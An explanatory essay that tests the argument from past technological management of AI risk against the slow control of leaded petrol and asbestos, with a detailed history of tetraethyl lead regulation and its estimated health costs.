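# Leaded petrol, asbestos and tobacco: do hazards controlled only after decades of harm count as successes in arguments for optimism about AI?

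## What is the argument from past management, and what does its list of examples leave out?

The argument from past management is the inference that people will probably manage the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) because they managed the risks of earlier technologies. Those who make it usually point to cars, aircraft, nuclear weapons or the chemicals that thinned the ozone layer. They seldom mention leaded petrol (motor fuel with a lead compound added to stop engines knocking), asbestos (a fibrous mineral that builders used for insulation and fireproofing) or tobacco. Governments restricted all three only decades after there was good evidence of harm, and a very large number of people fell ill or died in the meantime. Whether these cases count for or against the argument depends on what "managed" means and on what those who list examples are trying to show.

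### The argument and its clearest statement

Written out, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Earlier technologies brought serious dangers.
2. People managed those dangers.
3. AI is another technology of the same kind.
4. So people will probably manage AI's dangers too.

Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, gave the argument from past management its clearest form in July 2023. Some weeks earlier, according to Kelly in *Bill Gates says AI risks are real but nothing we can't handle*, Microsoft's chief technology officer and dozens of AI researchers had signed a one-sentence letter that listed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Gates was calmer in *The risks of AI are real but manageable*, arguing that people had controlled the new threats created by earlier major innovations. "We've done it before," he wrote. His main example was the car.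 The first crash came soon after the first cars, but governments introduced speed limits, safety standards, licences and drink-driving laws instead of banning cars. He added that people had "come out better off in the end" despite the turbulence caused by personal computers and the Internet. For the gravest risks, Gates pointed to the nuclear non-proliferation regime, the system of treaties and inspections meant to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. He wrote that it had prevented all-out nuclear war despite its faults, and that governments should consider a similar global body for AI. He concluded that this record was the best reason to believe that people can manage the risks of AI.

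The essay was more guarded than its slogan. Gates limited it to risks that were already present or soon would be, such as deepfakes, cyberattacks and lost jobs. He set aside the question of an AI able to learn any subject or task, so anyone who uses the essay against fears of extinction is applying his argument to a risk he didn't address. He also wrote that governments needed to move fast.

Gates mostly wrote that people *can* manage the risks, but the full argument from past management concludes that they *probably will*. A few cases in which governments controlled a dangerous machine are enough to show that it is possible. Estimating how likely it is requires a success rate, which has to take into account the failures and the late successes as well as the quick ones. Ten successes in ten cases would lead to a very different forecast from ten in fifty.

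Forecasters call such a rate a *base rate*: the share of past cases of some kind that had a given outcome, used as a starting estimate for a new case. The set of past cases is the *reference class*. Suppose a bank wants to know whether a new restaurant will last five years. If 40 of the last 100 restaurants in the town did so, the base rate is 40 per cent and those 100 restaurants are the reference class. If the bank had counted only restaurants with first-time owners, it would have got a different number. If it had surveyed only restaurants that are still open, it would have missed those that closed, and the trade would have looked safer than it is. This is *survivorship bias*, which means judging a whole group from the members that came through well and are therefore easy to recall.

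### What Gates gave up, and what he kept

Gates no longer makes the argument in its 2023 form. That year he expected AI to change work about as much as the personal computer did, and less dramatically than the Industrial Revolution. In a January 2025 interview with the magazine Wired, excerpted in investingLive's *Bill Gates says prior macro-economic analogies don't apply to AI* (2025), he said that people who compared AI with electricity, tractors or microcomputers "don't get it". He also said that the good outcomes of earlier technological revolutions were "no guide for this one".

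Gates set out his new position at length in August 2026 in *The choices we make about AI now are critical*, where he called for a plan to ensure that the good outweighs the bad. In *Guest essay*, an abridged version, he wrote that "analogies to the effects of past innovations are misleading". His reasons were that American workers' move from farms to offices took several generations and the new jobs needed human thought, whereas AI spreads quickly and can do the thinking itself. He told Axios that the chance of "a net negative outcome" on the current course was very high (*Bill Gates sounds the alarm on an AI transition*, 2026). In a New York Times interview carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer, he called the AI era "utterly, absolutely, completely, totally different" (*Bill Gates warns AI is more dangerous than Big Tech will admit*, 2026). In 2023 he had opposed a temporary halt to new AI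 developments. In the 2026 essay, as Axios reported, he wrote that he would probably support a credible plan to slow AI down worldwide, though he did not expect one.

The argument does not fail just because Gates, its best-known proponent, has dropped it. He rejected the third premise because he no longer thinks AI is the same kind of technology as those in the record. He left the second premise largely alone, and does not seem to doubt that the record is good. *AI and the crucial decisions that lie ahead, according to Bill Gates* (2026), a set of longer extracts that the Italian newspaper Il Foglio printed, proposes a new international organisation for AI that would borrow from nuclear inspections, aviation rules and the agreements to protect the ozone layer.

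### A different claim: that people exaggerate

This argument is often made alongside another claim about history, and the two are easily confused. The other claim is that people usually overestimate the dangers of new technology, so they are probably overestimating the dangers of AI. In a June 2023 essay for his firm a16z, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen argued that every new technology that matters had set off a "moral panic", from electric lighting and the car to radio and the Internet. The computer scientist Yann LeCun argued along similar lines that month at the Munk Debate, a public debate in Toronto on whether AI poses an existential threat. He said that Socrates had opposed writing, that the Catholic Church had opposed the printing press, and that people had once feared train passengers could not breathe at 50 kilometres an hour. When Yoshua Bengio, another leading AI researcher,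 said that AI was unprecedented because it could design improved copies of itself, LeCun answered that people had made the same argument about computers fifty years before.

Gates and Andreessen both used the car as an example, but to support different claims. Gates listed it as a real danger that laws had reduced to a tolerable level, while Andreessen listed it as the object of a panic. If the danger had been imaginary, there would have been nothing to manage, and the car would not be evidence that people manage dangers well.

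Andreessen also weakened his version of the argument by conceding in the a16z essay that many new technologies had led to bad outcomes, and that a panic does not prove there is nothing to worry about. A history of panics therefore cannot show whether fears about AI are justified. He was firmer about jobs, writing that people had feared for hundreds of years that machines would take all the work, had insisted each time that "this time is different", and had been wrong each time. Gates now makes the claim that Andreessen was mocking. They disagree about whether displaced workers will again find other work that machines cannot do. Past false alarms do little to settle that question, because no earlier machine could substitute for human thought across so many jobs at once.

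The more basic problem with the exaggeration claim is survivorship bias. Writing, printing, trains and computers all turned out safe enough to keep, so it is easy to find warnings about them that now look foolish. People who warned about passenger airships, certain pesticides and food additives that proved to cause cancer were right, so nobody cites their warnings as examples of panic. The usual examples therefore support only the narrower claim that people overestimate the risks of technologies that turn out to be safe. Applying that claim to AI requires already knowing that AI will turn out to be safe, which is the point in dispute. A defender might answer that most inventions are safe from the start, but that makes it hard to explain why societies set up regulators.

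A better reply is that these technologies were not safe at first. Almost any machine can be built in far more wrong ways than right ones, and engineers found the right ones by trial and correction. Engine fires destroyed vehicles of every type before designers learned to fit firewalls and fire suppression systems, which even combat jets now carry despite the extra weight. People could treat AI the same way, trying many designs and cleaning up after the ones that fail.

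This reply has some force, but it gives up the original claim that the fears were exaggerated. Its defenders now accept that the dangers were real and argue that people dealt with them, which is the argument from past management again. The reply also depends on people noticing each failure and surviving it. And a critic can use the same reasoning to reach the opposite conclusion by naming technologies that correction did not rescue, such as passenger airships.

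LeCun made this second argument as well as the first. In an interview before the debate, he told Griffiths (2023) that making AI safe was "just another engineering problem", comparable to making turbojets safe, and that demanding the answer in advance was like demanding safe turbojets in 1930. He said people abandon technologies that prove too dangerous, as they did the nuclear-powered cars and rockets that some took seriously in the 1950s. He also argued that only people with bad intentions have an incentive to build dangerous machines: "If they're dangerous, people will not want them." Cigarettes are a counterexample, because many people want them despite the danger.

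### Harms that take decades to appear

Trial and correction works best when errors are easy to see. An engine fire is obvious at once, but many harms to health are not. *Latency* is the time between exposure to a hazard and the illness it causes. When it lasts decades, a product can look safe for most of a working life. The *knowledge date* is the year from which the harm counts as known. The *control date* is the year in which a ban, or an equally effective restriction, took effect in a stated country or worldwide. The *control lag* is the number of years from the knowledge date to the control date.

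An invented case shows how these interact. Factories begin using a substance in 1920, and it causes a disease exactly 30 years after exposure. Doctors have good evidence by 1955, and the government bans the substance in 1985, a control lag of 30 years. A worker exposed in 1984 falls ill in 2014, so new cases appear for about three decades after the ban. Workers who fall ill between 1955 and 1985 inhaled the substance before anyone had good evidence, so a prompt ban would not have helped them. It would have prevented the illness of people exposed after 1955, which is the *avertable harm*. Every case of that harm appears after the 1985 ban, when the problem seems solved.

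Real cases are less tidy, partly because people can dispute both dates. Kannampilly (2021), in *Leaded petrol runs out of gas, century after first warnings*, reported that Algeria, the last country to use leaded petrol, exhausted its supplies in July 2021, nearly a century after doctors first warned about the fuel. But the United States, China and India had stopped using it by 2002. The lag is therefore much longer when measured worldwide from the first warning than when measured in a single country from later, stronger evidence. Either figure is fair to cite as long as the writer states the dates.

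Leaded petrol, asbestos and tobacco are all *slowly managed hazards*, meaning dangers that governments restricted only decades after there was good evidence of harm. Companies sold all three on a very large scale, and much of the damage developed so slowly that people could keep using the products without noticing it.

### Two ways to leave a case out

Some lists of examples leave out leaded petrol, asbestos and tobacco altogether. Gates's 2023 essay mentioned cars, computers, the Internet, pocket calculators, email fraud and nuclear weapons, but none of these three hazards. Nor were they among the models he chose for an AI body in 2026. Pessimists about AI can leave them out too. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote a book warning that superhuman AI would kill everyone, answer the charge of panic on the book's website, in *Aren't people always panicking and overreacting to things?*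 They reply that some feared dangers are real and others are not, so each case has to be judged on its details. That is sound advice, but their two technological examples of real threats are nuclear war, which humanity avoided, and the hole in the ozone layer, which a treaty repaired.

It would be fair to answer that the examples are meant as illustrations, not as a sample. In that case they support the claim that we can control a dangerous technology, but not the claim that we probably will. An example's strength as evidence depends on how it was chosen. We could learn a little about other dangerous technologies from a case drawn at random, but we learn almost nothing from one that an advocate picked because it ended well, since everyone already knew that at least one such case existed.

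The other omission is the harm done before a hazard was controlled, which is harder to notice because the case itself is listed as a success. Gates, for example, compared the present state of AI to the uncertain years before speed limits and seat belts, but gave no figure for road deaths in those years. A case can also be counted as a success too early. In 2023 Gates included the Internet among the upheavals that people had come through better off. In the 2026 extracts he wrote that people were only beginning to understand what the Internet, and especially social media, can do to young people.

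The end of leaded petrol is the clearest example. Guterres (2021), in *Secretary-General's message on the global phase-out of leaded petrol*, celebrated an "international success story" on behalf of the United Nations. DW's *Last country halts the sale of leaded petrol* (2021) reported that the head of the UN Environment Programme called the ban "a huge milestone". Her agency estimated that eliminating the fuel prevents 1.2 million premature deaths a year. If ending the use of leaded petrol prevents deaths on that scale, then using it was causing premature deaths every year, though the number in any one year depended on how many countries and cars still burned it.

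Writers at the time acknowledged the delay. Kannampilly's headline mentioned the century of warnings, and writers at the Indian magazine Down To Earth joined the celebration while remarking how hard it is to undo a wrong once people have ignored the evidence. Later lists that describe the case only as "managed" leave out the harm.

Adding missing cases to the list does not correct its other omission, the harm done before each hazard was controlled. Someone who adds leaded petrol but counts it as "managed" ends up with a longer run of successes than before. Counting the earlier harm would change how each case scores.

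## Why was leaded petrol sold for decades after its first deaths, and what did it cost?

Leaded petrol solved an engineering problem cheaply, and in the 1920s the companies that sold it persuaded American health officials to leave it on the market until someone proved that it harmed the public. The officials then let those companies run the research, and for nearly forty years hardly anyone else did any. By the early 1970s American drivers were burning about 200,000 tons of lead a year. Researchers have since estimated the damage at hundreds of millions of lost IQ points and more than a million early deaths a year, though both figures depend on assumptions that need checking.

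### Engine knock and the ways to stop it

A petrol engine squeezes a mixture of fuel and air inside a cylinder and lights it with a spark. Squeezing the mixture harder gets more power from each litre of fuel, but squeezing it too hard makes part of it explode before the flame reaches it. This causes a knocking noise and wastes power. A fuel's *octane* rating measures how well it resists knocking.

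In December 1921 Thomas Midgley, who worked for Charles Kettering at the General Motors research laboratory in Dayton, Ohio, discovered that a few grams of *tetraethyl lead*, a liquid compound of lead, stopped engine knock when added to a gallon of petrol. The amount needed cost a penny (Kovarik 2005, *Ethyl-leaded Gasoline*). The laboratory also knew of other remedies. Ethyl alcohol worked just as well at 10 to 20 per cent of the blend, benzene worked too, and refiners were learning to make petrol that knocked less. Midgley discussed alcohol and benzene in an engineering paper of 1922, and in an internal memo he called alcohol "the fuel of the future".

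Kovarik thinks General Motors chose lead for the money. In 1923 Midgley calculated that the company could capture a fifth of the petrol market and make three cents a gallon, or about $36 million a year. Lead was also cheaper to use, since a few grams raised octane as much as a pint or more of alcohol. Even in the 1980s, government economists found that every other way of raising octane cost refiners more at the margin. Alternatives therefore existed but cost more, which is a weaker defence of lead than the companies' claim in 1925 that there were none.

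### From the first sale to the 1926 report

Warnings about leaded petrol came before it went on sale on 1 February 1923. In October 1922 the chemist William Mansfield Clark wrote to the US Public Health Service that lead dust would probably hang in the air of busy streets. According to Rosner and Markowitz's *A 'Gift of God'?*, an assistant surgeon general then wanted experiments, but the head of the division that would have run them objected that they might take a year. He thought ordinary use of the fuel would show whether it was dangerous. The Surgeon General, Hugh Cumming, then asked the chairman of the chemical company DuPont whether anyone had considered the public's health. Midgley replied that they had given the question very serious thought but had no experimental data.

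General Motors paid a government agency, the Bureau of Mines, to test exhaust fumes on animals. The terms became stricter as the work went on. By August 1924 the Ethyl Corporation, which General Motors and its partners had set up to sell the additive, was asking for the right to approve the Bureau's findings before publication, and the Bureau agreed.

In the last week of October 1924, workers who made tetraethyl lead at Standard Oil's plant in Bayway, New Jersey, began to hallucinate and convulse. Of the 49 men in the unit, five died and 35 fell seriously ill. Reporters soon learned of earlier deaths at the General Motors site in Dayton and at a DuPont factory. Midgley blamed careless workers. He washed his hands in the liquid in front of journalists to show it was safe, although he had taken a long holiday in Florida the year before to recover from lead poisoning. New York City, Philadelphia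 and several states banned the fuel. The day after the fifth Bayway death, the Bureau of Mines announced that the animals in its tests had come to no harm. Alice Hamilton of Harvard, a leading authority on lead, pointed out that the investigators had kept the cages well ventilated and had not let lead dust build up.

The deaths exposed only one of leaded petrol's two dangers. Men in the factories breathed concentrated tetraethyl lead and collapsed within days, but this poisoning was obvious and better equipment could largely prevent it. The other danger was that everyone else would breathe small amounts of lead dust from exhaust pipes for the rest of their lives. Rosner and Markowitz quote Hamilton as granting that safety rules might work inside a factory, and then asking how anyone would "control the whole country".

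She was speaking at a conference that the Surgeon General called in Washington on 20 May 1925. Frank Howard, representing the Ethyl Corporation, described the additive as an "apparent gift of God" that would save petroleum. Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, predicted that lead poisoning would develop so gradually that nearly everyone would be using the fuel before the public and the government noticed. Most of the public health specialists there took neither side and thought it unfair to ban a useful product without proof. The president of the American Public Health Association said that nothing in the statistics of the large cities would justify a ban. Ethyl suspended sales that month while a committee of university experts investigated.

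The committee took seven months and examined 252 workers in two Ohio cities:

- 77 drivers who used leaded petrol and 36 who did not;
- 57 garage and filling-station workers who handled leaded petrol and 21 who did not;
- 61 men from factories with heavy lead dust, for comparison.

Doctors found some damaged red blood cells but no clear outward signs of lead poisoning. In January 1926 the committee reported that there were "at present no good grounds" for a ban.

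The study could not have found the most important harm, because it covered people at work and left out children, and the drivers had used the fuel for about two years at most. The committee warned that longer use might lead to slow, less obvious disease, and urged Congress to pay for further research under the Surgeon General. Sales resumed, but none of that research took place.

The committee also had a poor estimate of how much lead people would breathe. One member, Reed Hunt, estimated the level in street air from a test by Ethyl in which most of the lead seemed to stay inside the engine. According to Kovarik, a government survey in 1961 found levels over a hundred times higher than Hunt had estimated.

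### Kehoe's rule

Robert Kehoe was a young doctor whom Kettering had hired in 1924 to investigate the factory poisonings. At the 1925 conference he promised that the companies would withdraw leaded petrol at once if anyone showed that it was an actual hazard. Until then, he argued, nobody should discard such a useful material "on the basis of opinion". The historian Alan Loeb named this principle the Kehoe rule, and *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe's Paradigm of "Show Me the Data"* (Nriagu, 1998) describes how it worked in practice. The fuel stayed on sale unless critics could prove it harmful. Every study leaves some uncertainty, so the industry could always ask for more data. If the fuel was harmful, the public would bear the harm for the decades it took to prove it.

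Henderson wanted the opposite rule, under which nobody could sell such a substance until its makers had proved it harmless. Emery Hayhurst, an Ohio health official who secretly consulted for Ethyl, objected in a private letter that the same argument would rule out petrol itself and "the thousand and one other poisons" of modern life. He had a point despite his conflict of interest, because nobody can prove that a substance is harmless in every circumstance. The 1926 committee had proposed a workable compromise, which was to sell the fuel and pay independent scientists to watch for harm. The Public Health Service allowed the sales but dropped the independent monitoring, accepting Kehoe's advice that the industry should pay for any further studies.

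Kehoe ran that research for about four decades as medical director of Ethyl and head of a laboratory at the University of Cincinnati. The lead industry built the laboratory and paid his salary, apart from one dollar a year from the university. He taught that lead occurs naturally in the body, that the body gets rid of it, and that it does no harm below a threshold. He put the threshold for adults at 80 micrograms (millionths of a gram) per decilitre of blood (µg/dL), after having volunteers eat or breathe lead and looking for symptoms that a doctor could detect. American health authorities now follow up any child with a level of 3.5 µg/dL or more.

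Meanwhile the number of cars grew. Cerling, Fernandez and Smith (2026) calculate in *Lead in archived hair documents a decline in lead exposure to humans* that American petrol in 1970 contained about 960 grams of lead for every person in the country.

### Patterson and Needleman

The first effective challenge came from Clair Patterson, a geochemist at the California Institute of Technology. He was trying to work out the age of the Earth from the lead in meteorites, but stray lead from the air, his clothes and his hair kept contaminating his samples. Once he had built a laboratory clean enough to keep it out, he saw that earlier scientists had mistaken pollution for the natural background. In September 1965 he wrote that the average American was suffering "severe chronic lead insult". According to Caltech, he estimated that people carried up to 100 times as much lead as their ancestors had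 before industry.

This undermined Kehoe's central claim. Kehoe had measured people in a polluted world, found lead in all of them, and concluded that lead in the body was natural. As a reviewer of Patterson's paper, he recommended publishing it so that others could demolish it. Both men testified to a Senate committee in 1966. Patterson lost research funding over his stand and nearly lost his job, but later measurements of Arctic ice and deep-sea sediment supported him.

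Patterson had shown that people carried far too much lead, but not that ordinary amounts made them ill. Herbert Needleman, a psychiatrist, took up that question in the 1970s. Lead leaves the blood within weeks but stays in milk teeth, so he and his colleagues measured childhood exposure by collecting teeth from about 2,500 schoolchildren. Their main results, published in 1979, showed that the more lead a child's teeth contained, the worse the child did at school, even among children with no sign of poisoning.

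Poor children tend both to live with more lead and to do worse at school for other reasons, so Needleman adjusted for family circumstances. Researchers in other countries later found the same pattern. A scientist who worked with the lead industry accused him in 1982 of manipulating data, and a law firm that represented Ethyl suggested a second inquiry in 1991. Investigators cleared him both times.

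### How the United States took the lead out

Regulators had started to act before Needleman published, at first to protect pollution-control equipment in new cars. The Clean Air Act of 1970 required carmakers to cut three other exhaust pollutants by 90 per cent. General Motors wanted to do this with a *catalytic converter*, a device in the exhaust that breaks pollutants down on a platinum surface. Lead ruins the platinum, so the new cars needed unleaded fuel. General Motors, which had introduced leaded petrol and sold its share of Ethyl in 1962, now had a commercial reason to get rid of leaded petrol.

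The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) also proposed limits on health grounds in February 1972. According to *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation to Remove Lead*, the official in charge had trouble finding scientists who would support the plan in public. The agency issued a rule in 1973 and Ethyl sued. A panel of judges threw the rule out in 1974 as "arbitrary and capricious", but the full court restored it in 1976. The full court held that the law was precautionary and that the agency did not have to prove actual harm before acting, which reversed Kehoe's rule for leaded petrol.

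Filling stations began to sell unleaded petrol in the mid-1970s, and the lead content of leaded petrol fell in steps. In 1985 about 40 per cent of petrol sold was still leaded, partly because drivers liked its lower price. In 1983 more than 15 per cent of the vehicles that needed unleaded petrol were running on leaded, which ruined their catalytic converters.

EPA then decided to cut the limit from 1.10 grams of lead per leaded gallon to 0.50 in July 1985 and 0.10 in January 1986. *Costs and Benefits of Reducing Lead in Gasoline*, by EPA economists Schwartz, Pitcher and colleagues (1985), set out what this would cost and save. To estimate the cost, they ran a computer model of American refineries at the old and new limits and took the difference. Their results for 1986, the first full year, were as follows.

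| Effect of the 0.10 gram limit in 1986 | Millions of 1983 dollars |
|---|---|
| Children's medical care and remedial schooling | 600 |
| Adult blood pressure | 5,897 |
| Other exhaust pollutants | 222 |
| Vehicle maintenance | 914 |
| Fuel economy | 187 |
| Total benefits | 7,821 |
| Extra refining costs | 608 |
| Net benefit | 7,213 |
| Net benefit without blood pressure | 1,316 |

The largest estimated benefit was also the least certain. Two new studies had linked lead to high blood pressure in men, and the economists used them to predict about 5,000 fewer deaths in 1986. They valued each death avoided at $1 million. EPA did not rely on this estimate because other scientists had not had time to examine the studies. Even without it, the benefits were more than three times the cost.

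The estimate for children was deliberately low. Schwartz and colleagues expected the rule to keep 172,000 children below 25 µg/dL in 1986, and they allowed $3,500 for each: $900 for medical care and $2,600 for extra teaching. They gave no value to preventing lasting damage to a child's intelligence, or to benefits for children already below that level. The two items for cars total $1,101 million in savings to drivers on spark plugs, exhausts, oil and fuel. This is more than refiners were expected to spend, so by these estimates the rule would have paid for itself even if lead had been harmless.

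The Center for Progressive Regulation argues, however, that admirers of cost-benefit analysis give it too much credit in this case, and that it played only a supporting role in the last stage. The timing supports this, because by that stage carmakers had needed unleaded fuel for ten years and the court had already settled the legal question, in 1976. The economists' work helps explain why EPA made such a steep final cut, but not why the phase-down began.

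By 1986 petrol in the United States contained 98 per cent less lead than in 1970. Leaded fuel made up less than 1 per cent of sales by 1 January 1996, when the country banned it for road vehicles but still allowed it for aircraft, racing cars, farm machinery and boats. People had largely forgotten the earlier controversy by the time Chicago banned leaded petrol in 1984. Kovarik relates that the New York Times called Chicago's ordinance the first of its kind, although the newspaper had reported on New York's own ban sixty years before.

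If 1986 is the control date for the United States, the control lag is 60 years from the committee's warning in 1926, 21 years from Patterson's paper in 1965, or 7 years from Needleman's main study in 1979. The 7-year figure is hard to defend, because the evidence came late partly for lack of independent scientists looking for it. On the other hand, Henderson and Hamilton had good reasons for their fears in 1925 but no measurements of harm to the public. Counting from 1965 is a reasonable compromise, though it leaves out four decades in which a few well-designed studies might have settled the matter.

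### The rest of the world

The Soviet Union and Japan also began removing lead early, and most of Europe had banned leaded petrol by 2000. Poorer countries took longer. According to The LEAD Group, an Australian campaign organisation, 82 countries were still using leaded petrol in 2002, when the United Nations helped set up a partnership of governments and companies to end its use. Algerian filling stations stopped selling it in July 2021, according to The Irish Times' *UN hosts online celebration to mark end of leaded petrol*. That was 98 years after the first sale and 56 years after Patterson's paper.

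These different dates make it possible to test whether petrol was the source of the lead in people's blood. *Relation of blood lead levels and lead in gasoline* (Angrand, Collins and colleagues, 2022) gathered studies from every inhabited continent and found that in every country with data, blood lead fell after the government took lead out of petrol. In the United States, the share of young children with blood lead at or above 10 µg/dL dropped from nearly 80 per cent in the late 1970s to under 5 per cent in the early 1990s. In Mumbai, blood lead stayed roughly level while the concentration of lead in petrol halved, but petrol sales in India doubled over the same years, so the total amount of lead hardly changed.

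Governments were also restricting lead in paint and plumbing, which must explain some of the fall. But the American economists found that blood lead rose every summer, when people drove more, and fell in winter, which paint and pipes would not easily explain. They concluded that petrol had supplied about half of the lead in Americans' blood during the 1970s.

### Counting the lost IQ points

*Half of US population exposed to adverse lead levels in early childhood* (McFarland, Hauer and Reuben, 2022) is the best-known estimate of the damage. It estimates how much lead every American alive in 2015 had in their blood as a small child, and how that lead affected their intelligence.

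For children born since the mid-1970s they could use a national health survey, which took blood from 11,616 children aged one to four between 1976 and 2016. There were no such national measurements for earlier years, so they predicted them from the amount of leaded petrol that Americans used. They took the years 1976 to 1993, when they had both sets of numbers, and fitted a curve. For the share of children below 5 µg/dL it was

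share = 0.87 − (7.94 × 10⁻⁶)L + (1.77 × 10⁻¹¹)L²

where L is the year's consumption of leaded petrol. With no leaded petrol, the formula gives 87 per cent of children below 5. At the consumption levels of the early 1970s it gives practically none. The curve accounts for 93 per cent of the variation in the years used to fit it. The researchers fitted similar curves for six higher bands of blood lead and applied them to each year back to 1940.

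They then took a *dose-response curve*, which gives the expected harm at each level of exposure, from an earlier analysis that had pooled studies of children in several countries. On this curve, the first few micrograms do the most damage. Mills and Peckham (2022), in *Lead exposure from general aviation emissions in the UK*, cite one study in which children lost 7.4 IQ points as their blood lead rose from 0 to 10 µg/dL, but only another 2.5 points between 10 and 30.

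For each birth year, McFarland and colleagues multiplied the number of people in each blood-lead band by the IQ loss for that band, then added up the results. For example, the roughly 20.8 million Americans born between 1966 and 1970 had lost an average of 5.9 points, or about 123 million points in total. The total for all Americans alive in 2015 was 824 million points, an average of 2.6 for each of 318 million people. More than 170 million of them had blood-lead levels above 5 µg/dL in early childhood, the level at which doctors in 2015 would have followed up a child.

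An average loss of 2.6 IQ points is too small for people to notice in themselves, but the most heavily exposed people lost more. Among people born between 1966 and 1975, about 7 per cent had blood lead levels above 30 µg/dL. They lost an average of 7.4 points, enough to move some children who were already struggling into the range of intellectual disability.

The total has three limitations. The blood lead levels before 1976 are predictions, which assume that the relationship between leaded petrol use and blood lead was the same when use was rising as when it was falling. The count also leaves out everyone who had died by 2015, so it understates the loss over the whole century. But it includes lead from paint, pipes and every other source, so petrol accounts for only part of the 824 million points. If petrol supplied half of the lead in a child's blood, removing it would have saved less than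 half of the lost points, because points are lost fastest at low blood lead levels.

### Mental illness, hair and deaths

The same three researchers applied their method to mental health in 2024 and estimated that lead had caused 151 million extra mental disorders among Americans. Duke Today's *20th Century Lead Exposure Damaged American Mental Health* reports this as 151 million Americans who lost some well-being, but one person can have several disorders. The generation born between 1965 and 1980 was affected most. Aaron Reuben compared the effect for most people to a low-grade fever, which makes life slightly harder but doesn't send them to a doctor. This estimate is less certain than the one for IQ because it assumes that lead caused all of the link with mental illness found in earlier studies, and researchers have studied that link much less than the one with intelligence.

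A smaller study from Utah measured lead directly in hair. Cerling and colleagues collected fresh samples from local people, along with childhood hair their families had kept, the oldest from 1916. Lead averaged 60.5 parts per million in the 1960s, 49.7 in the 1970s, 14.9 in the 1980s and 0.5 since 2020, a fall of roughly a hundredfold. The study had only 47 samples, with fewer than eleven for each period before 2020. Two large lead smelters also operated nearby until about 1972, so the early lead cannot all be attributed to petrol. But hair from the 1970s still contained nearly as much lead as hair from the 1960s, and the steep drop came in the 1980s as lead was removed from petrol. That timing points towards petrol, though the evidence is weak with so few samples.

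When Algeria became the last country to stop selling leaded petrol in 2021, the United Nations repeated a ten-year-old estimate that the phase-out averted 1.2 million deaths each year. NRDC's *United Nations Declares Victory in Global Eradication of Leaded Gasoline* (2011) traces the figure to a paper by Thomas Hatfield and Peter Tsai of California State University, Northridge, which the UN Environment Programme had commissioned. Hatfield and Tsai were estimating the benefit of the nearly worldwide phase-out that had already happened by 2011, so very little of it came from Algeria.

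Estimates of deaths from lead also vary widely. *Global health burden and cost of lead exposure in children and adults* (Larsen and Sánchez-Triana, 2023) attributed 5.5 million deaths from heart and circulatory disease in 2019 to lead from all sources, six times the figure in the Global Burden of Disease study, the standard international reference. Because estimates of even current deaths differ this much, the figure of 1.2 million a year is better read as an indication of scale than as a measurement.

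Hatfield and Tsai also credited the phase-out with preventing 58 million crimes, according to UN News' *Phase-out of leaded petrol brings huge health and cost benefits*. The proposed explanation is that lead makes children more impulsive, so crime rises and falls about twenty years after exposure does. Hall (2013) reviewed the evidence in *Did the elimination of lead from petrol reduce crime in the USA*. Studies comparing whole cities, states or countries attribute 56 to 90 per cent of the variation in crime rates to lead, while studies following individual children into adulthood typically attribute less than 1 per cent to it. Hall concluded that lead probably played a small part. The studies of individuals deserve more weight, since many other things changed in the same cities over the same decades.

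### What remains

Small piston-engined aircraft still burn leaded fuel. The usual grade contains 0.56 grams of tetraethyl lead per litre. Mills and Peckham counted about 370,000 homes in Great Britain within four kilometres of an airfield that these planes use. In Michigan, children who lived within one kilometre of an airport were 25 per cent more likely to have blood lead above 5 µg/dL than those who lived more than four kilometres away. An American company won approval for an unleaded substitute in 2021, but it costs more than leaded fuel.

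Much of the lead from cars is still in the soil, which will probably stay contaminated for centuries. *Environmental lead risk in the 21st century* (Chen, Gazze and colleagues, 2025) estimates that leaded petrol released more than nine million tonnes of lead worldwide. Wind and traffic stir up the soil, and lead from petrol still makes up 30 to 40 per cent of the lead in London's airborne dust, more than twenty years after Britain stopped selling the fuel for ordinary cars.

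Most new lead exposure comes from sources other than petrol. The world now produces about 16 million tonnes of lead a year, about 85 per cent of it for batteries, and backyard recyclers in poorer countries break up old batteries with little protection for themselves or their neighbours. Coal smoke and adulterated spices add to the exposure, and lead paint is still legal in about half of all countries. Larsen and Sánchez-Triana estimate that children under five lost 765 million IQ points to lead in 2019, when Algeria was one of the last countries still selling leaded petrol for cars.

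## Why do people still die of asbestos long after it was known to kill?

The lead in children's blood fell within a few years of governments taking it out of petrol. Britain banned asbestos in 1999, a century after a factory inspector first warned about it, but yearly deaths from mesothelioma, a cancer that asbestos causes, kept rising for about another decade. Most of the people who died had breathed the dust between 1950 and 1980. Doctors already knew in 1950 that asbestos scarred the lungs, and from 1955 they had good evidence that it caused cancer, but the safety rules covered only a small part of the workforce.

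### The mineral and the diseases

Asbestos is the name for six minerals that split into fine fibres. The most important are chrysotile (white asbestos), amosite (brown) and crocidolite (blue). According to the US Geological Survey, the fibres are strong and flexible, withstand heat and chemicals, and conduct little electricity. Gee and Greenberg write in *Asbestos*, a history for the European Environment Agency's collection on late responses to hazards, that manufacturers had developed more than 100 asbestos products within twenty years after the first chrysotile mine opened in Canada in 1879.

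Some of the benefits of asbestos were real, such as brake linings that stopped cars and boiler insulation that saved fuel. One writer claimed in 1919 that asbestos could have prevented 95 per cent of the 2,216 deaths in theatre fires during the 1870s and 1880s. *Asbestos Revisited* (Scientific American, 1997) observed that the problem would never have become so serious if people had not valued the material so highly.

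The danger comes from breathing the dust. A fibre just thick enough to see is a bundle of about two million finer ones, which sawing or wear can release. The thinnest reach the deepest parts of the lung, where the body can neither dissolve them nor easily clear them out. Three main diseases follow:

- *Asbestosis* is scarring that stiffens the lungs and leaves the sufferer short of breath. It usually takes ten or more years of exposure.
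- *Lung cancer* from asbestos typically appears 20 to 25 years after a person first breathes the dust. In one large American study, asbestos alone multiplied the risk by five and smoking alone by ten, but the two together multiplied it by more than fifty.
- *Mesothelioma* is a cancer of the lining of the chest or abdomen. A few months of exposure can be enough to cause it, it takes about 40 years on average to appear, and it usually kills within a year of the first symptoms.

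Scientists still disagree about the relative danger of the three types of asbestos, and many regard white asbestos as the least harmful. The World Health Organization's cancer agency had concluded by 1986 that all three cause cancer and that nobody knew of a safe level for any of them.

### Warnings and the first rules

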